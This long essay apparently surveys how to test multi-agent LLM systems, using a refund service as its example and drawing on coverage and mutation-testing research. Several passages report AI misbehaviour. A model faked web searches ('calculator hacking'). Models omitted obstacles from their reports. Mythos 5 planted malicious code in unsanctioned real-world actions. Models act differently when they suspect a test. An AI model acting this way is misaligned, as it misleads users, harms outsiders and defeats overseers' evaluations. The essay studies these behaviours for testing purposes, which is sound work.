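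Mistakes can also outlast the conversation in which they began. The same report describes an experiment called the AI Village, in which one agent invented a list of 93 contacts. Another created an empty file with a matching name, and the agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four of them spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. A test that looked at each agent's replies separately could miss how the empty file led other agents to believe in the invented list.

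A team of agents can also be safer than its members, since a good specialist may catch the coordinator's mistakes. But Reid and colleagues cite a study of a planner, an executor and a critic in which the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. If the coordinator makes a mistake in 5% of cases and the specialist catches a fifth of them, mistakes still reach customers in 4% of cases. Testers can measure how many mistakes the specialist catches by giving it hand-offs with deliberate errors.

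When the whole system fails, the team needs to know whether the interaction between agents was responsible. In their security review, Yang and colleagues recommend removing the interaction and comparing the results. For the refund service, the team could rerun the failed case with a correct hand-off written by a person. If the specialist fails just as often, the problem lies with the specialist. If it fails less often, the coordinator's hand-offs are making the problem worse, and if it never fails, the failure probably depends on both agents. The comparison needs repeated runs, and it can't explain failures that are themselves interactions, such as collusion between two agents, because removing the interaction removes what is being tested.

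Reid and colleagues summarise their advice in the 2026 report as "Test the system, not its components." They recommend starting with few agents and few permitted actions in a closed environment, then gradually making the tests more realistic. They also suggest deliberately introducing faults, such as a missing agent, a garbled hand-off or two tools that return contradictory results. Tests of single agents are still worth running first, because they need fewer resources and make the causes of failures easier to find.

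### Where roads and refund requests differ

The vehicle method relies on physical limits and ordered values, which the messages sent to agents don't have. A car can't cut in at 900 km/h or appear from nowhere, so an engineer can justify the limits on the ranges in a logical scenario. Values between those limits also have an order. A gap of 22 m lies between 20 m and 25 m, and the car's behaviour often, though not always, changes smoothly across that range. Nobody can say which message lies halfway between "I want my money back" and "my lawyer will be in touch", so testers can't use the service's replies to those two to predict how it would handle one in between.

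Exposure in traffic is also well documented and usually changes slowly. A company's logs show how often its customers ask for late refunds, but those figures can become outdated in an afternoon. If 1 customer in 100,000 uses a phrase that makes the specialist ignore the 30-day rule, and somebody posts that phrase online, 1 in 100 might soon be using it. The failure rate for that scenario hasn't changed, but its exposure and the number of failures expected from it have both risen a thousandfold.

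Vehicle testers do use opponents that adapt, within limits. *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Franco-Vivo, 2025) simulated pedestrians on a 99-metre stretch of road, including some that planned their movements to get close to the car. Their speed and acceleration were limited, like a real pedestrian's. With few pedestrians on the road, the more capable ones covered fewer situations, because each test stopped as soon as it had produced a useful near-conflict. An attacker who writes to the refund service has no such physical limits, can try thousands of messages, and can study each reply before choosing the next. Weighting such attacks by their past frequency makes little sense, because a successful attack will become more frequent.

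Finally, a car has one job, whereas operators can give a general-purpose agent tasks that its developers never considered. Reid and colleagues' 2026 report identifies this as one reason companies struggle to approve such agents. Conventional risk assessment begins with a full list of what the system will do, and nobody can write one for these agents. The usual response is to restrict the agent until someone can write that list.

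For the refund service, that reply works fairly well. The company can limit the service to refunds, cap each payment at 200, require every hand-off to include the order number and date, and have the payment tool reject a second refund for the same order. If ordinary code enforces these rules, they act a little like the physical limits on a road, and the amount and order number become parameters with real limits. As long as that code is correct, the service can't pay more than 200 at a time or refund an order twice, however a customer words a message. The team can test the code with the methods that already work for programs.

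The restrictions don't limit what customers can say, and the service could still make a false promise or refuse a valid refund in many ways. Restrictions this tight also leave agents with mostly narrow, procedural tasks, as Reid and colleagues point out, so a company that wants a general assistant would have to give up much of what it wanted.

Declaring a domain also protects the service only if something keeps the service within that domain. De Gelder and colleagues distinguish the conditions a vehicle is designed for from those it will actually meet, and they leave measuring the difference to future research. The company running the refund service might add a filter that passes out-of-domain messages to a person. If 10% of messages are outside the domain and the filter misses 5% of those, the agents still receive one out-of-domain message for every 200 messages sent to the service. The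 company therefore needs scenarios that test the filter, and others that test how the two agents handle the messages it misses.

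## Do test suites with higher coverage find more failures?

Teams usually pay to raise coverage because they hope to find more failures. Researchers have tested many times whether higher coverage does this for ordinary programs. Eight of the earlier studies that Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) review in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* found some link between coverage and fault detection that the number of tests alone did not explain. Their own, much larger experiment did not find a strong correlation, though other researchers dispute their method.

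### Mutants

To compare test suites, researchers need programs with known faults. Mutation testing produces many of these programs. A tool makes one small change to a copy of the program, such as negating a condition or deleting a function call, and runs the tests on this altered copy, called a mutant. If a test passes on the original but fails on the mutant, it has "killed" the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

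In the shop's five-line refund program, changing `days <= 30` to `days < 30` creates a mutant. The tests for day 10 and day 45 run every line and both branches, but they also pass on the mutant, so it survives. A test for day 30 would fail on the mutant and kill it.

Some mutants can't be killed because the change doesn't affect the program's behavior. For example, a counter that goes up by one and stops at exactly 10 behaves the same if it stops at "10 or more". Mutants are also simpler than many real faults, though Inozemtseva and Holmes cite evidence that how well a suite kills mutants is a fairly good guide to how well it finds real faults.

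### The dispute over size

Inozemtseva and Holmes studied five large Java programs, each with between 628 and 7,947 developer-written tests. They drew 31,000 random suites of fixed sizes (3, 10, 30, 100 tests and so on) from these tests and measured each suite's coverage and mutation score.

Across test suites of different sizes, the correlation between coverage and mutation score was between 0.79 and 0.95, where 1 means that ranking the suites by coverage puts them in the same order as ranking them by mutants killed. But a suite of 1,000 tests will usually cover more code and kill more mutants than a suite of 10. Among suites of the same size, the correlation fell to between 0.46 and 0.85 for one program, Apache POI, and to roughly zero for another, Joda Time. Stricter kinds of coverage correlated with mutation score no more strongly than statement coverage did.

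*Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), presented at the same conference, reported that statement coverage predicts mutation scores well. Gopinath and colleagues compared the existing suites of a few hundred projects, one per project, because developers usually have one suite to judge and seldom choose among thousands.

Six years later, Gopinath and Holmes co-wrote a paper that tried to resolve the contradiction. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) argues that comparing random suites of a fixed size is a misleading way to control for size. Developers write tests to exercise a feature or reproduce a bug, and the number of tests follows from that; they don't draw 100 tests from a pool. Fixing the size also removes much of the variation in coverage. If every random suite of 100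 tests covers between 40% and 45% of a program, comparing those suites gives little evidence about the benefit of going from 45% to 90%.

They also object on statistical grounds to studies that record only whether a suite found one particular fault. If 90% of suites find the fault, even a perfect relationship with coverage gives a correlation of about 0.58, which looks moderate. This is a smaller problem for Inozemtseva and Holmes, who measured what share of many mutants each suite killed, than for a later study of real faults that used the same design.

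Chen and colleagues then ran a different experiment on 231 real faults. For each fault, they picked developers' tests at random, keeping only those that covered something new, until no remaining test could add coverage. They did this 100 times per fault and compared the results with random sets of the same size. On average, the sets chosen for coverage found the fault more often. Choosing tests to kill mutants worked no better while coverage could still increase, but it remained useful after that, so the best strategy was to choose tests for coverage first and then to kill mutants.

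These results are compatible. Among random suites of equal size, slightly higher coverage is weak evidence of a better suite, but choosing tests that reach something new works better than choosing them at random. The refund team has to decide which runs to pay for, so the experiment by Chen and colleagues is closer to its problem. They also found that cutting a suite down to the tests needed for full coverage made it much worse at finding faults, so adding no coverage isn't enough reason to delete a test.

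Later evidence is mixed too. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) summarises a study of two real systems, where coverage correlated moderately with finding faults in one and strongly in the other. It also describes another study, where fault detection rose substantially only once coverage was already high. Inozemtseva and Holmes could have missed such an effect, because their random suites rarely reached high coverage. For tests written by language models, *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) reports that correlations between coverage and finding real bugs stay below 0.5 across all suites, even when suite size is ignored. The correlations become moderate to strong when each model's suites are averaged into one point. Coverage may therefore be better for comparing two ways of producing tests than for judging a single suite.

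### Coverage inside a neural network

When a test runs a line of code, the program at least carries out the instruction on that line. Neural networks have no such lines, so researchers counted neurons instead, the small units in a network that each output a number for a given input. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test.

A high output from a neuron doesn't correspond to any requirement, and raising neuron coverage doesn't necessarily expose more defects. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) cite a 2020 evaluation that found neuron coverage and defect detection don't always rise together, and they therefore judge tests by the failures they expose.

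In *RACC*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show how poorly neuron measures can perform in safety tests of language models. Their own measure records the model's internal activity on 100 harmful prompts and extracts the 64 directions along which that activity varies most. Its six criteria count things such as how many of these directions a set of test prompts activates strongly, or how many pairs of directions it activates together.

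They started with a set of harmful prompts and added more prompts of various kinds. These are the average changes in score across three models on one of their two benchmarks, SorryBench:

| Prompts added | Five neuron measures | Six RACC measures |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests | +21.6% | +0.8% |
| Rewordings of prompts already in the set | +7.8% | +1.7% |
| Other harmful prompts | +8.7% | +5.8% |
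| Attacks that succeeded | +9.6% | +7.7% |

Adding harmless requests raised the neuron measures more than twice as much as adding successful attacks did, so a team could raise its "safety coverage" without testing any attacks. RACC's ranking of the four additions was much more sensible, although successful attacks raised its score only slightly more than other harmful prompts did.

This comparison shows that the score responds to the right kinds of prompt, but not that a team pursuing a higher score would discover more unknown failures. The directions also come from the 100 starting prompts, so the denominator may omit dangers that those prompts don't cover.

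### Covering what the prompt asks for

In *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues (2026) count requirements instead of neurons. They study programs that a language model writes from a prompt, and treat each sentence that states a requirement as an obligation. To decide whether a test covers a sentence, they ask a model whether the test fits the prompt, then artificially increase the model's attention to that sentence. The test covers the sentence if the model becomes sufficiently more confident.

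One of their examples is a function that averages the whole numbers from *n* to *m* and should return −1 if *n* is greater than *m*. A faulty version leaves out the −1 rule. Any ordinary test runs every line. A test with *n* = 7 and *m* = 5 exposes the fault but doesn't increase line coverage, because the missing rule has no line to run. Coverage of requirements would show that the −1 rule is untested without this test.

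Test suites with higher prompt coverage were more likely to find a fault, after controlling for the number of tests. For suites of three tests, going from no coverage to full coverage raised the chance of finding a fault by 15 or 39 percentage points on an easier set of programming tasks and by 7 or 9 points on a harder set, depending on the model used to measure coverage. The increase was smaller for larger suites.

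They also had a model write extra tests for faulty programs, guided either by lines that no test had run or by requirements that no test had covered:

| Tasks | Guide | Programs in which a test triggered the fault | Programs in which a test detected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (easier) | Lines | 54 of 88 | 16 of 88 (18.2%) |
| HumanEval+ (easier) | Requirements | 81 of 88 | 43 of 88 (48.9%) |
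| LiveCodeBench (harder) | Lines | 35 of 68 | 16 of 68 (23.5%) |
| LiveCodeBench (harder) | Requirements | 52 of 68 | 39 of 68 (57.4%) |

A test triggers a fault if the faulty program and a correct one behave differently on it. To detect the fault, the test must also expect the correct answer. Tests written to cover lines often triggered a fault but missed it, probably because the model that wrote them was given the faulty program and based the expected answers on its behavior. The requirements led tests to more faults and also supplied better expected answers, but only the first is an effect of coverage. FLARE's comparison with other fuzzers also mixes these two effects, because only FLARE had an oracle for most of the failures.

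The idea fits the refund service well, since its 30-day rule is a sentence in a prompt. But the method needs access to a model's attention, which companies with closed models don't provide, and Tambon and colleagues tested it on short Python tasks. Line coverage also remained useful, because tests guided by it found nine faults that tests guided by requirements missed.

### What a complete test library reveals

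Wan and Wang avoid the argument over mutants by running every test in a finite library, much as Halin and colleagues did by building every version of JHipster. They study visual question answering, in which a model receives a picture and a question about it.

The researchers altered each picture in five ways, such as blurring it, and each question in five ways, such as adding typos. They applied each alteration at four strengths, which made 20 versions of each picture and 20 of each question, or 400 combinations for each of 1,500 questions. Four models gave about 2.6 million answers in total.

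In one case, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "black" when either the picture was slightly blurred or the question contained a few wrong characters, but it answered "brown" when both changes were made. The model passed the unaltered question, all 40 single changes and all 25 combinations at maximum strength, and it failed on only four of the 400 combinations.

Both models often failed combinations of changes even when they had passed each change alone. Qwen2.5-VL passed the unaltered version and all 40 single changes for 540 questions, but failed at least one combination for 28.7% of them. The newer Qwen3-VL failed at least one for 25.8% of its 658 such questions. Only about 0.5% of the individual combinations failed, so an average pass rate would have looked excellent. Among the questions for which the models also passed all 25 maximum-strength combinations, Qwen2.5-VL still failed another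 combination in the library for 14.1%, and Qwen3-VL for 11.4%.

Knowing every result, Wan and Wang could compare ways of choosing 25 combinations to test:

| How testers choose 25 combinations | Affected questions found, Qwen2.5-VL | Affected questions found, Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering array | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Order learned from other models' failures | 80% | 80% |

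The covering arrays did better than random choice, as in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, but a simple guess about where failures would occur did even better. The refund team might similarly start with its weakest specialist model and the full set of tools. This is a good way to find failures quickly, but it guarantees nothing about the combinations left for later.

The guarantee from a covering array depends on how testers define the factors, so two teams can both report 100% pairwise coverage when only one is certain to trigger a given failure. Wan and Wang's arrays treat the type and strength of each change as separate factors, four in all, and 25 tests cover every pair of values. The blur failure occurs only with particular values of all four factors, so those 25 tests may easily miss it. If testers instead treat "slightly blurred" as one of 20 values of a single picture factor,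 and do the same for the question, covering every pair takes all 400 tests, which include the combination that fails.

The team has the same choice in the refund service. If it combines the specialist's model and tool set into one factor with nine values, pairwise coverage takes 27 configurations instead of nine. Unlike the nine-row array, those 27 include every triple of specialist model, tool set and prompt.

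The failures in this study were mostly repeatable. When Wan and Wang reran the two Qwen models' failures, about 90% occurred again, while fewer than 1% of comparable passing cases failed. A manual review of 71 failures clearly supported only 57. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and always chose the most likely next word. Agents at ordinary settings vary far more, so a library of agent results needs repeated runs.

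### Ten widely used agents

For agents, the most direct evidence on coverage and faults comes from the harness. Xiong and colleagues planted artificial faults (mutants) in ten popular systems. On average, developers' tests detected 33.60% of them, while running 44.27% of the lines and 41.18% of the branches in the code that depends on the model's output.

| Agent | Lines run | Mutants killed |
|---|---|---|
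| Kimi Code | 93% | 71% |
| Roo Code | 68% | 61% |
| OpenClaw | 57% | 53% |
| OpenHands | 55% | 42% |
| Aider | 54% | 35% |
| SWE-agent | 45% | 24% |
| Browser Use | 28% | 25% |
| PR-Agent | 27% | 17% |
| GPT Researcher | 11% | 4% |
| RD-Agent | 5% | 4% |

Ranking the agents by coverage gives the same order as ranking them by mutants killed, except that SWE-agent and Browser Use swap places. Gopinath and colleagues found a similar result across projects. Part of this agreement is unavoidable, because a test can't kill a mutant in a line it never runs.

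The table also shows that tests can run code without detecting faults in it. SWE-agent's tests ran far more of the code than Browser Use's but killed slightly fewer mutants. Across the ten systems, about 38% of mutants were in code that no test ran, and another 26% were in code that tests ran without detecting the change. Tests therefore killed a little over half of the mutants they reached. If developers covered every remaining line with tests like their existing ones, the tests would still miss roughly 44% of the mutants. Coverage of this code is therefore reliable for finding gaps in testing, but not for judging how good the tests are.

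Xiong and colleagues suggest that orchestration code had the lowest coverage because it depends on what has already happened in the run, whereas tool calls follow a stated format. A test of orchestration code has to reconstruct that history, with every message and stored value in the form the harness requires. Kimi Code's developers wrote reusable helpers for this, which probably explains much of its lead.

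Xiong and colleagues built a test generator, HarnessTester, that looks for uncovered code and gives a language model guidance on those expected forms. They tried it on 250 past bugs that the projects' own tests had missed, telling each generator which function or class contained the bug:

| Generator | Past bugs found, of 250 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| HarnessTester | 43 | 7 |
| HarnessTester without the guidance | 15 | 5 |
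| Best existing generators | 2 | 0 |

HarnessTester found 122 bugs in current versions of the agents. Of these, 88 were previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 of those 88 when the paper appeared. For example, Browser Use left passwords and other secrets readable in its saved history when they were inside a nested list, because the code that hides secrets skipped such lists. Generating the tests for all the current versions cost about $82.

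This is good evidence that testing neglected harness code finds real bugs, but weaker evidence for coverage as a measure. In a separate comparison, HarnessTester's gain in line coverage was somewhat less than twice that of the best existing generators, yet it found more than 20 times as many past bugs, so realistic set-ups and correct expected results must have mattered a great deal. It also missed 207 of the 250 bugs, even though it was directed to the relevant code. Because these tests replace the model with scripted replies, they can't show whether specialist C is worse than specialist A.

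### An experiment for agent configurations

None of these studies tests whether covering more pairs of an agent's settings finds more failures for the same money. The refund service is small enough to test this directly. Running each of its 1,620 combinations of configuration and message kind 30 times takes 48,600 runs, or about 16 hours at one minute per run with 50 runs at a time.

With all the results stored, researchers could replay thousands of smaller test plans without running another agent. Each plan would have 60 runs, enough for an array that covers every pair of settings and message kinds. For each run, they would draw one of the 30 stored outcomes, so the results would still reflect the agents' variation. They could compare these arrays with plans chosen at random, plans that change one setting at a time and plans based on an experienced tester's guesses. They could also check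 whether the random plans that happened to cover more pairs found more failures, which is the question Inozemtseva and Holmes asked.

Every plan would need the same oracle, fixed in advance, so that better judging isn't mistaken for better coverage. Researchers should count distinct causes as well as failed runs, since one common fault could otherwise dominate the result. Planting faults would be a poor shortcut, because the choice of faults would determine the result. Pairwise testing, for example, will do well if the faults need two settings and badly if they need four. The failures have to arise naturally, and in several different deployments, because results from one refund service would apply only to that service. The runs that Wiedmann and colleagues released would be a start for studying a single agent.

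A team could also use the stored results to test whether failure rates for pairs of agent settings predict those for triples. In *TESTIFAI*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) altered the inputs of image and text classifiers in one or two ways at a time and trained a second model to predict accuracy under three or four changes together. The second model's overall error was below 7%, and the method needed 60 to 80% fewer calls to the classifier. The model predicts average accuracy, though, and Wan and Wang's results show how much an average can hide. If predictions for agent settings were equally accurate, a team could use most of its runs on the combinations where the predicted failure rate is high or uncertain.

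## What do the tests say about configurations never tested, or changed since?

Suppose the refund company's logs show that the nine configurations in its array carry 62% of real use. The team has run each of them 30 times without a failure, so it can be 95% confident that none fails in more than 15.9% of cases, the limit after correcting for nine configurations at once. The other 38% of customers get one of the 72 configurations that the team has never run, and as far as the tests show, those could fail every time. The limit on the failure rate across all customers is therefore

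$$0.62 \times 15.9\% + 0.38 \times 100\% \approx 48\%$$

Without further assumptions, the 270 clean runs guarantee only that the service's failure rate is at most 48%, though nobody would expect it to fail that often. Most of the 48% comes from untested use. Running the same nine configurations ten times as often would lower the limit only to 39%, and even proof that they never fail would leave it at 38%.

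### Choosing tests by use

Suppose six of the nine tested configurations carry 61% of use and the other three carry 1%. Three untested configurations carry 10%, 8% and 6%, and the remaining 69 share 14%. If every run is clean, different plans give very different limits:

| Plan | Runs | Share of use tested | Limit on overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-row array, 30 runs each | 270 | 62% | 48% |
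| Nine-row array, 40 runs each | 360 | 62% | 46% |
| Array plus the three popular configurations, 30 runs each | 360 | 86% | 28% |
| Nine most-used configurations, 30 runs each | 270 | 85% | 29% |
| Real cases picked at random, each in its own configuration | 270 | A sample of all use | 1.1% |

The last plan gives a much lower limit because every customer's case has the same chance of selection, which leaves no untested 38% that the team must assume fails. But the 1.1% limit is an average over customers, so a configuration that carries 1% of use could fail every time without exceeding it. A configuration that carries 0.2% of use has a 58% chance of not appearing in the sample. The array is still the better way to look for a failure that requires specialist C with the email tool, because the nine most-used configurations might never include that pair.

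Configurations should be weighted by how severe their faults could be as well as by how often they are used. Stoelinga and Timmer's *Interpreting a Successful Testing Process* measures the risk left after a system passes its tests as the number of faults still expected, weighted by severity. A rarely used configuration that can pay out large sums may need more test runs than a popular one that can only look up orders.

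OpenAI has tried sampling by use on a large scale. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations without identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. In 13 cases, the frequency of one of these kinds rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release. The replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those cases, and OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in 7.

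For the GPT-5.4 release, though, replay was no better overall than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as before. It did better mainly where rates really changed. Replay also can't find failures that are absent from the sample, and Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a replay of 1 million.

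### If failures need at most two settings

A company launching a new service has no traffic to replay, so it has to reason from the configurations it has tested. Suppose every failure is triggered by just one or two settings, and those settings cause it equally often in every configuration that includes them. The 270 clean runs then put an upper bound on the failure rate of every configuration, including the 72 untested ones.

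One untested configuration combines coordinator A, specialist C, prompt version 3 and the email tool. Row 3 of the array has the same two models and prompt, so it covers three of this configuration's six pairs. Rows 2, 6 and 7 each cover one of the other three pairs, which involve the email tool. If the untested configuration failed more than 10% of the time, the failure rates of those four rows would have to add up to more than 10%. The chance that all 120 of their runs would be clean would then be less than 5%.

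The same argument applies to all the other untested configurations, because each differs from one of the nine rows in a single setting. The overall limit falls from 48% to 10%, provided the team decided beforehand to claim the lower limit only if all 270 runs were clean.

Even if every test in the array passes, a combination of three settings can still cause failures in untested configurations. For example, three configurations combine specialist C, prompt version 2 and the email tool. None of them is in the array, and all of them could fail every time.

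*Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* makes a looser argument, treating uncovered combinations as a sign of remaining risk. Its example is a set of open-source tests for TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, which covered less than half of the pairs of settings and almost no triples. That is a reasonable warning, but a share of combinations isn't a failure rate, because it doesn't account for how often people use the missing ones.

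### Predicting the untested configurations

A statistical model can estimate the effect of each setting from the tested configurations, then use those effects to predict failure rates for the untested ones. In the earlier example, specialist A failed in 1% of cases without the email tool and 2% with it, while specialist C failed in 10% without it. If the tool also adds one percentage point to C's failure rate, C should fail in 11% of cases with it. If the tool doubles C's rate, as it did A's, C should fail in 20%. If specialist C and the email tool together trigger a new kind of failure, the true rate could be 100%.

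The nine-row array isn't enough to tell which is right. The model has nine numbers to estimate: a baseline and two differences for each of the four factors. Nine configurations are just enough to estimate them, leaving none to check whether the settings act separately. And if all 270 runs are clean, there are no failures to fit the model to.

Gringras's opposite results for Llama 4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in the same harness suggest that predictions from one model to another can get even the direction wrong. Williams and colleagues tried to predict a new release's misbehaviour in real use statistically, from the relationship between earlier models' misbehaviour and their scores on difficult prompts. Replaying traffic gave a closer estimate than this method did for 6 of the 9 kinds of misbehaviour they could compare.

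### Behaviours that appeared only once

Testers can also estimate how much they haven't seen yet. In the earlier example, forty runs of the refund service took ten different paths, four of which appeared only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next run takes a new path is the number of paths seen once divided by the number of runs:

$$\frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{4}{40} = 10\%$$

This is because if we leave out each of the forty runs in turn and compare its path with those of the other thirty-nine, the path is new in exactly four cases.

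Fuzzing researchers use this to decide when to stop testing. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) defines the remaining risk as the chance that the next test reveals a bug, and uses the chance that the test reaches new code as an upper limit on that risk. On real programs, the Good–Turing method's estimates were too high. A tester who waited for its estimate to fall below a threshold would waste seven times as long as one who used Lee and Böhme's estimator, which had a fifth of the median error.

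For agents, the bigger danger is that the method isn't cautious enough. A specialist that refunds 500 instead of 50 may follow a path already seen in testing, so a low chance of new paths doesn't imply a low chance of failure. The estimate also applies only to more runs of the same kind, so forty runs with specialist C can't show what specialist B would do.

The method works better on configurations themselves. If eight configurations appear exactly once in a random sample of 270 real cases, then about 3% of use (8/270) is in configurations the sample missed.

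### Extrapolating to rarer failures

A few hundred test messages may include none that reliably cause a failure, even if 100,000 customers together send one every week. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to estimate how bad the worst message in a much larger set will be.

They begin with the chance that each test message produces the failure, which can be small without being zero. Let *Q*(*n*) be the failure rate that only one message in *n* reaches. For large *n*, they expect it to follow

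$$-\ln Q(n) = c\,n^{-k}$$

and they fit the constants *c* and *k* to the ten messages with the highest failure rates. Suppose that in the refund service, one message in 10 causes a premature promise at least 0.1% of the time and one in 100 does so at least 1% of the time. The formula then gives these forecasts:

| One message in | Failure rate it reaches |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 100 | 1% (measured) |
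| 1,000 | 4.6% |
| 10,000 | 13% |
| 100,000 | 26% |

A company that expects 100,000 messages should expect at least one that fails about a quarter of the time, even though the worst messages in a small test seemed nearly harmless.

Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models from 2024, mostly with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is accurate enough to warn a company, but not to certify a service. Because the method uses only ten messages, a different test set can give a noticeably different forecast. The method also assumes that later messages come from the same source as the test messages, and attackers have good reason to violate that assumption.

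The refund team would also have to run each message hundreds of times to measure the small probabilities. Jones and colleagues could usually calculate the chance of a particular text directly from the model, but a premature promise can follow several steps and tool calls.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number of test runs needed by altering a model's internal activity so that it produces harmful replies more often, then correcting for the change. This is importance sampling, which vehicle testers use for very close cut-ins. With 500 samples, the method can estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000, whereas ruling out a rate that high by ordinary testing takes about 30,000 runs with no harmful replies. But it requires access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a closed model don't have.

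Both methods extrapolate to rarer events under the same model. An untested specialist is a different model, so neither helps with the 72 missing configurations.

### Combinations in use but missing from the tests

A team that doesn't want to rely on these assumptions can at least find out which combinations its customers use and its tests lack. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021), in *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement*, describe a way to compare two lists of configurations. Testers first used it to locate faults, by finding combinations that appear in failing tests but never in passing ones. The same comparison works for real use and tests. If *C*ₜ is the set of *t*-way combinations in use and *N*ₜ is the set in the tests, the missing share is

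$$\frac{|C_t \setminus N_t|}{|C_t|}$$

Here is a small example:

| | Coordinator | Specialist | Prompt | Tool set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | A | A | 1 | read, refund and email |
| Test 2 | A | C | 1 | read and refund |
| Test 3 | B | C | 2 | read and refund |
| Used by 60% of customers | A | A | 1 | read, refund and email |
| Used by 40% of customers | A | C | 2 | read, refund and email |

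Every setting in use appears in at least one test. But the two configurations in use contain 11 different pairs of settings, and the tests don't cover three of them: coordinator A with prompt 2, specialist C with the email tool, and prompt 2 with the email tool. These are 27% of the pairs, but the configuration that contains all three serves 40% of customers. Both figures are worth reporting.

The nine-row array would cover every pair, whatever configurations customers used. It would do much worse on triples, missing three of the four in any configuration outside the array.

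Kuhn and colleagues warn that a passing test rules out a combination as a cause of failure only if the system is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same result for the same input. For other systems, they compare how often a combination appears on each side. The refund team could set a minimum number of runs, so that a pair with 10,000 customers and one test run still counts as missing. It should also repeat the comparison regularly, because an operator can start using a new combination at any time.

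### What a change removes

Tests of specialist C are evidence about the version of model C that the team ran. When a new version replaces it, the old runs no longer describe any configuration that includes it. The same is true of an edited prompt or an updated tool:

| Change | Pairs affected | Configurations affected | Array rows to rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt version 2 edited | 9 of 54 | 27 of 81 | 3 of 9 |
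| Model C updated for the specialist only | 9 of 54 | 27 of 81 | 3 of 9 |
| Model C updated for both agents | 17 of 54 | 45 of 81 | 5 of 9 |
| Refund tool updated | 18 of 54 | 54 of 81 | 6 of 9 |
| Harness updated | 54 of 54 | 81 of 81 | 9 of 9 |

Suppose the three rows with specialist C carry 20% of real use. Updating C immediately lowers the share of use with valid tests from 62% to 42% and raises the limit on the overall failure rate from 48% to 65%, even though no test has failed. The team can then rerun each of those rows 30 times. If all 90 runs are clean, the limit returns to 48%.

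Many updates will be harmless, but without retesting, a team can only assume so. Even when the assumption is reasonable, as with a typo fix in a prompt, releases do introduce failures that nobody was looking for. With GPT-5.1, ChatGPT began using its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web, which Williams and colleagues call "calculator hacking". OpenAI wasn't tracking this behavior at the time, so the model could pass its release tests and still mislead users. Williams and colleagues later found that an audit of replayed traffic would have exposed the problem before release.

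The problem was already known, but its rate was still hard to predict. For GPT-5.4, the replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the test environment and the live product, and suspect that the most important difference was the software used to generate the replies. They estimate that without these differences, their largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been about 2.5-fold. The refund team should therefore test in the harness that customers use, because a simplified copy is a different configuration.

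Harness changes can also hide a model's new weakness. In two of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, extra instructions in its coding agent, Codex, substantially reduce these omissions. An operator who runs the same models in another harness can't count on that improvement.

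### Agents that recognise a test

Even a test of the right configuration is weak evidence if the agent behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. Recent work suggests that this is a serious problem for measuring misconduct, but probably a smaller one for measuring simple mistakes such as misreading a date.

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. In one run, the model tried to plant malicious code in a real software project unrelated to the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

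In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models through 100 simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while the newer Opus 5 did so in 1% and Opus 5.5 never did. Part of this improvement may be real, but the newer Claude models also suspected far more often that they were in a test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as their developers intend. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in its written reasoning in only 2% of runs. The researchers therefore can't confidently credit the lower rates to better alignment.

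Suspicion can distort results in the other direction too. GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32% of runs, but it said in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. It might have been more careful if it had believed real people were involved.

Asking a model what it would do can't replace testing it. Järviniemi and colleagues added more and more evidence to Mythos 5's notes that its target was a real person outside the exercise. The model increasingly agreed, when asked directly, that an attack would cause harm, but it kept attacking when it resumed the task. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

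GPT-5.2 can easily recognise conventional tests when asked. Williams and colleagues had it classify records of its own work as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of those from real use. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. The result doesn't show that the model notices tests unprompted or changes its behaviour during them.

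The effect on the refund team's limits could still be large. Suppose an agent recognises a share *r* of test runs and behaves perfectly in all of them. After 30 clean runs of one configuration, the limit on its failure rate with real customers is

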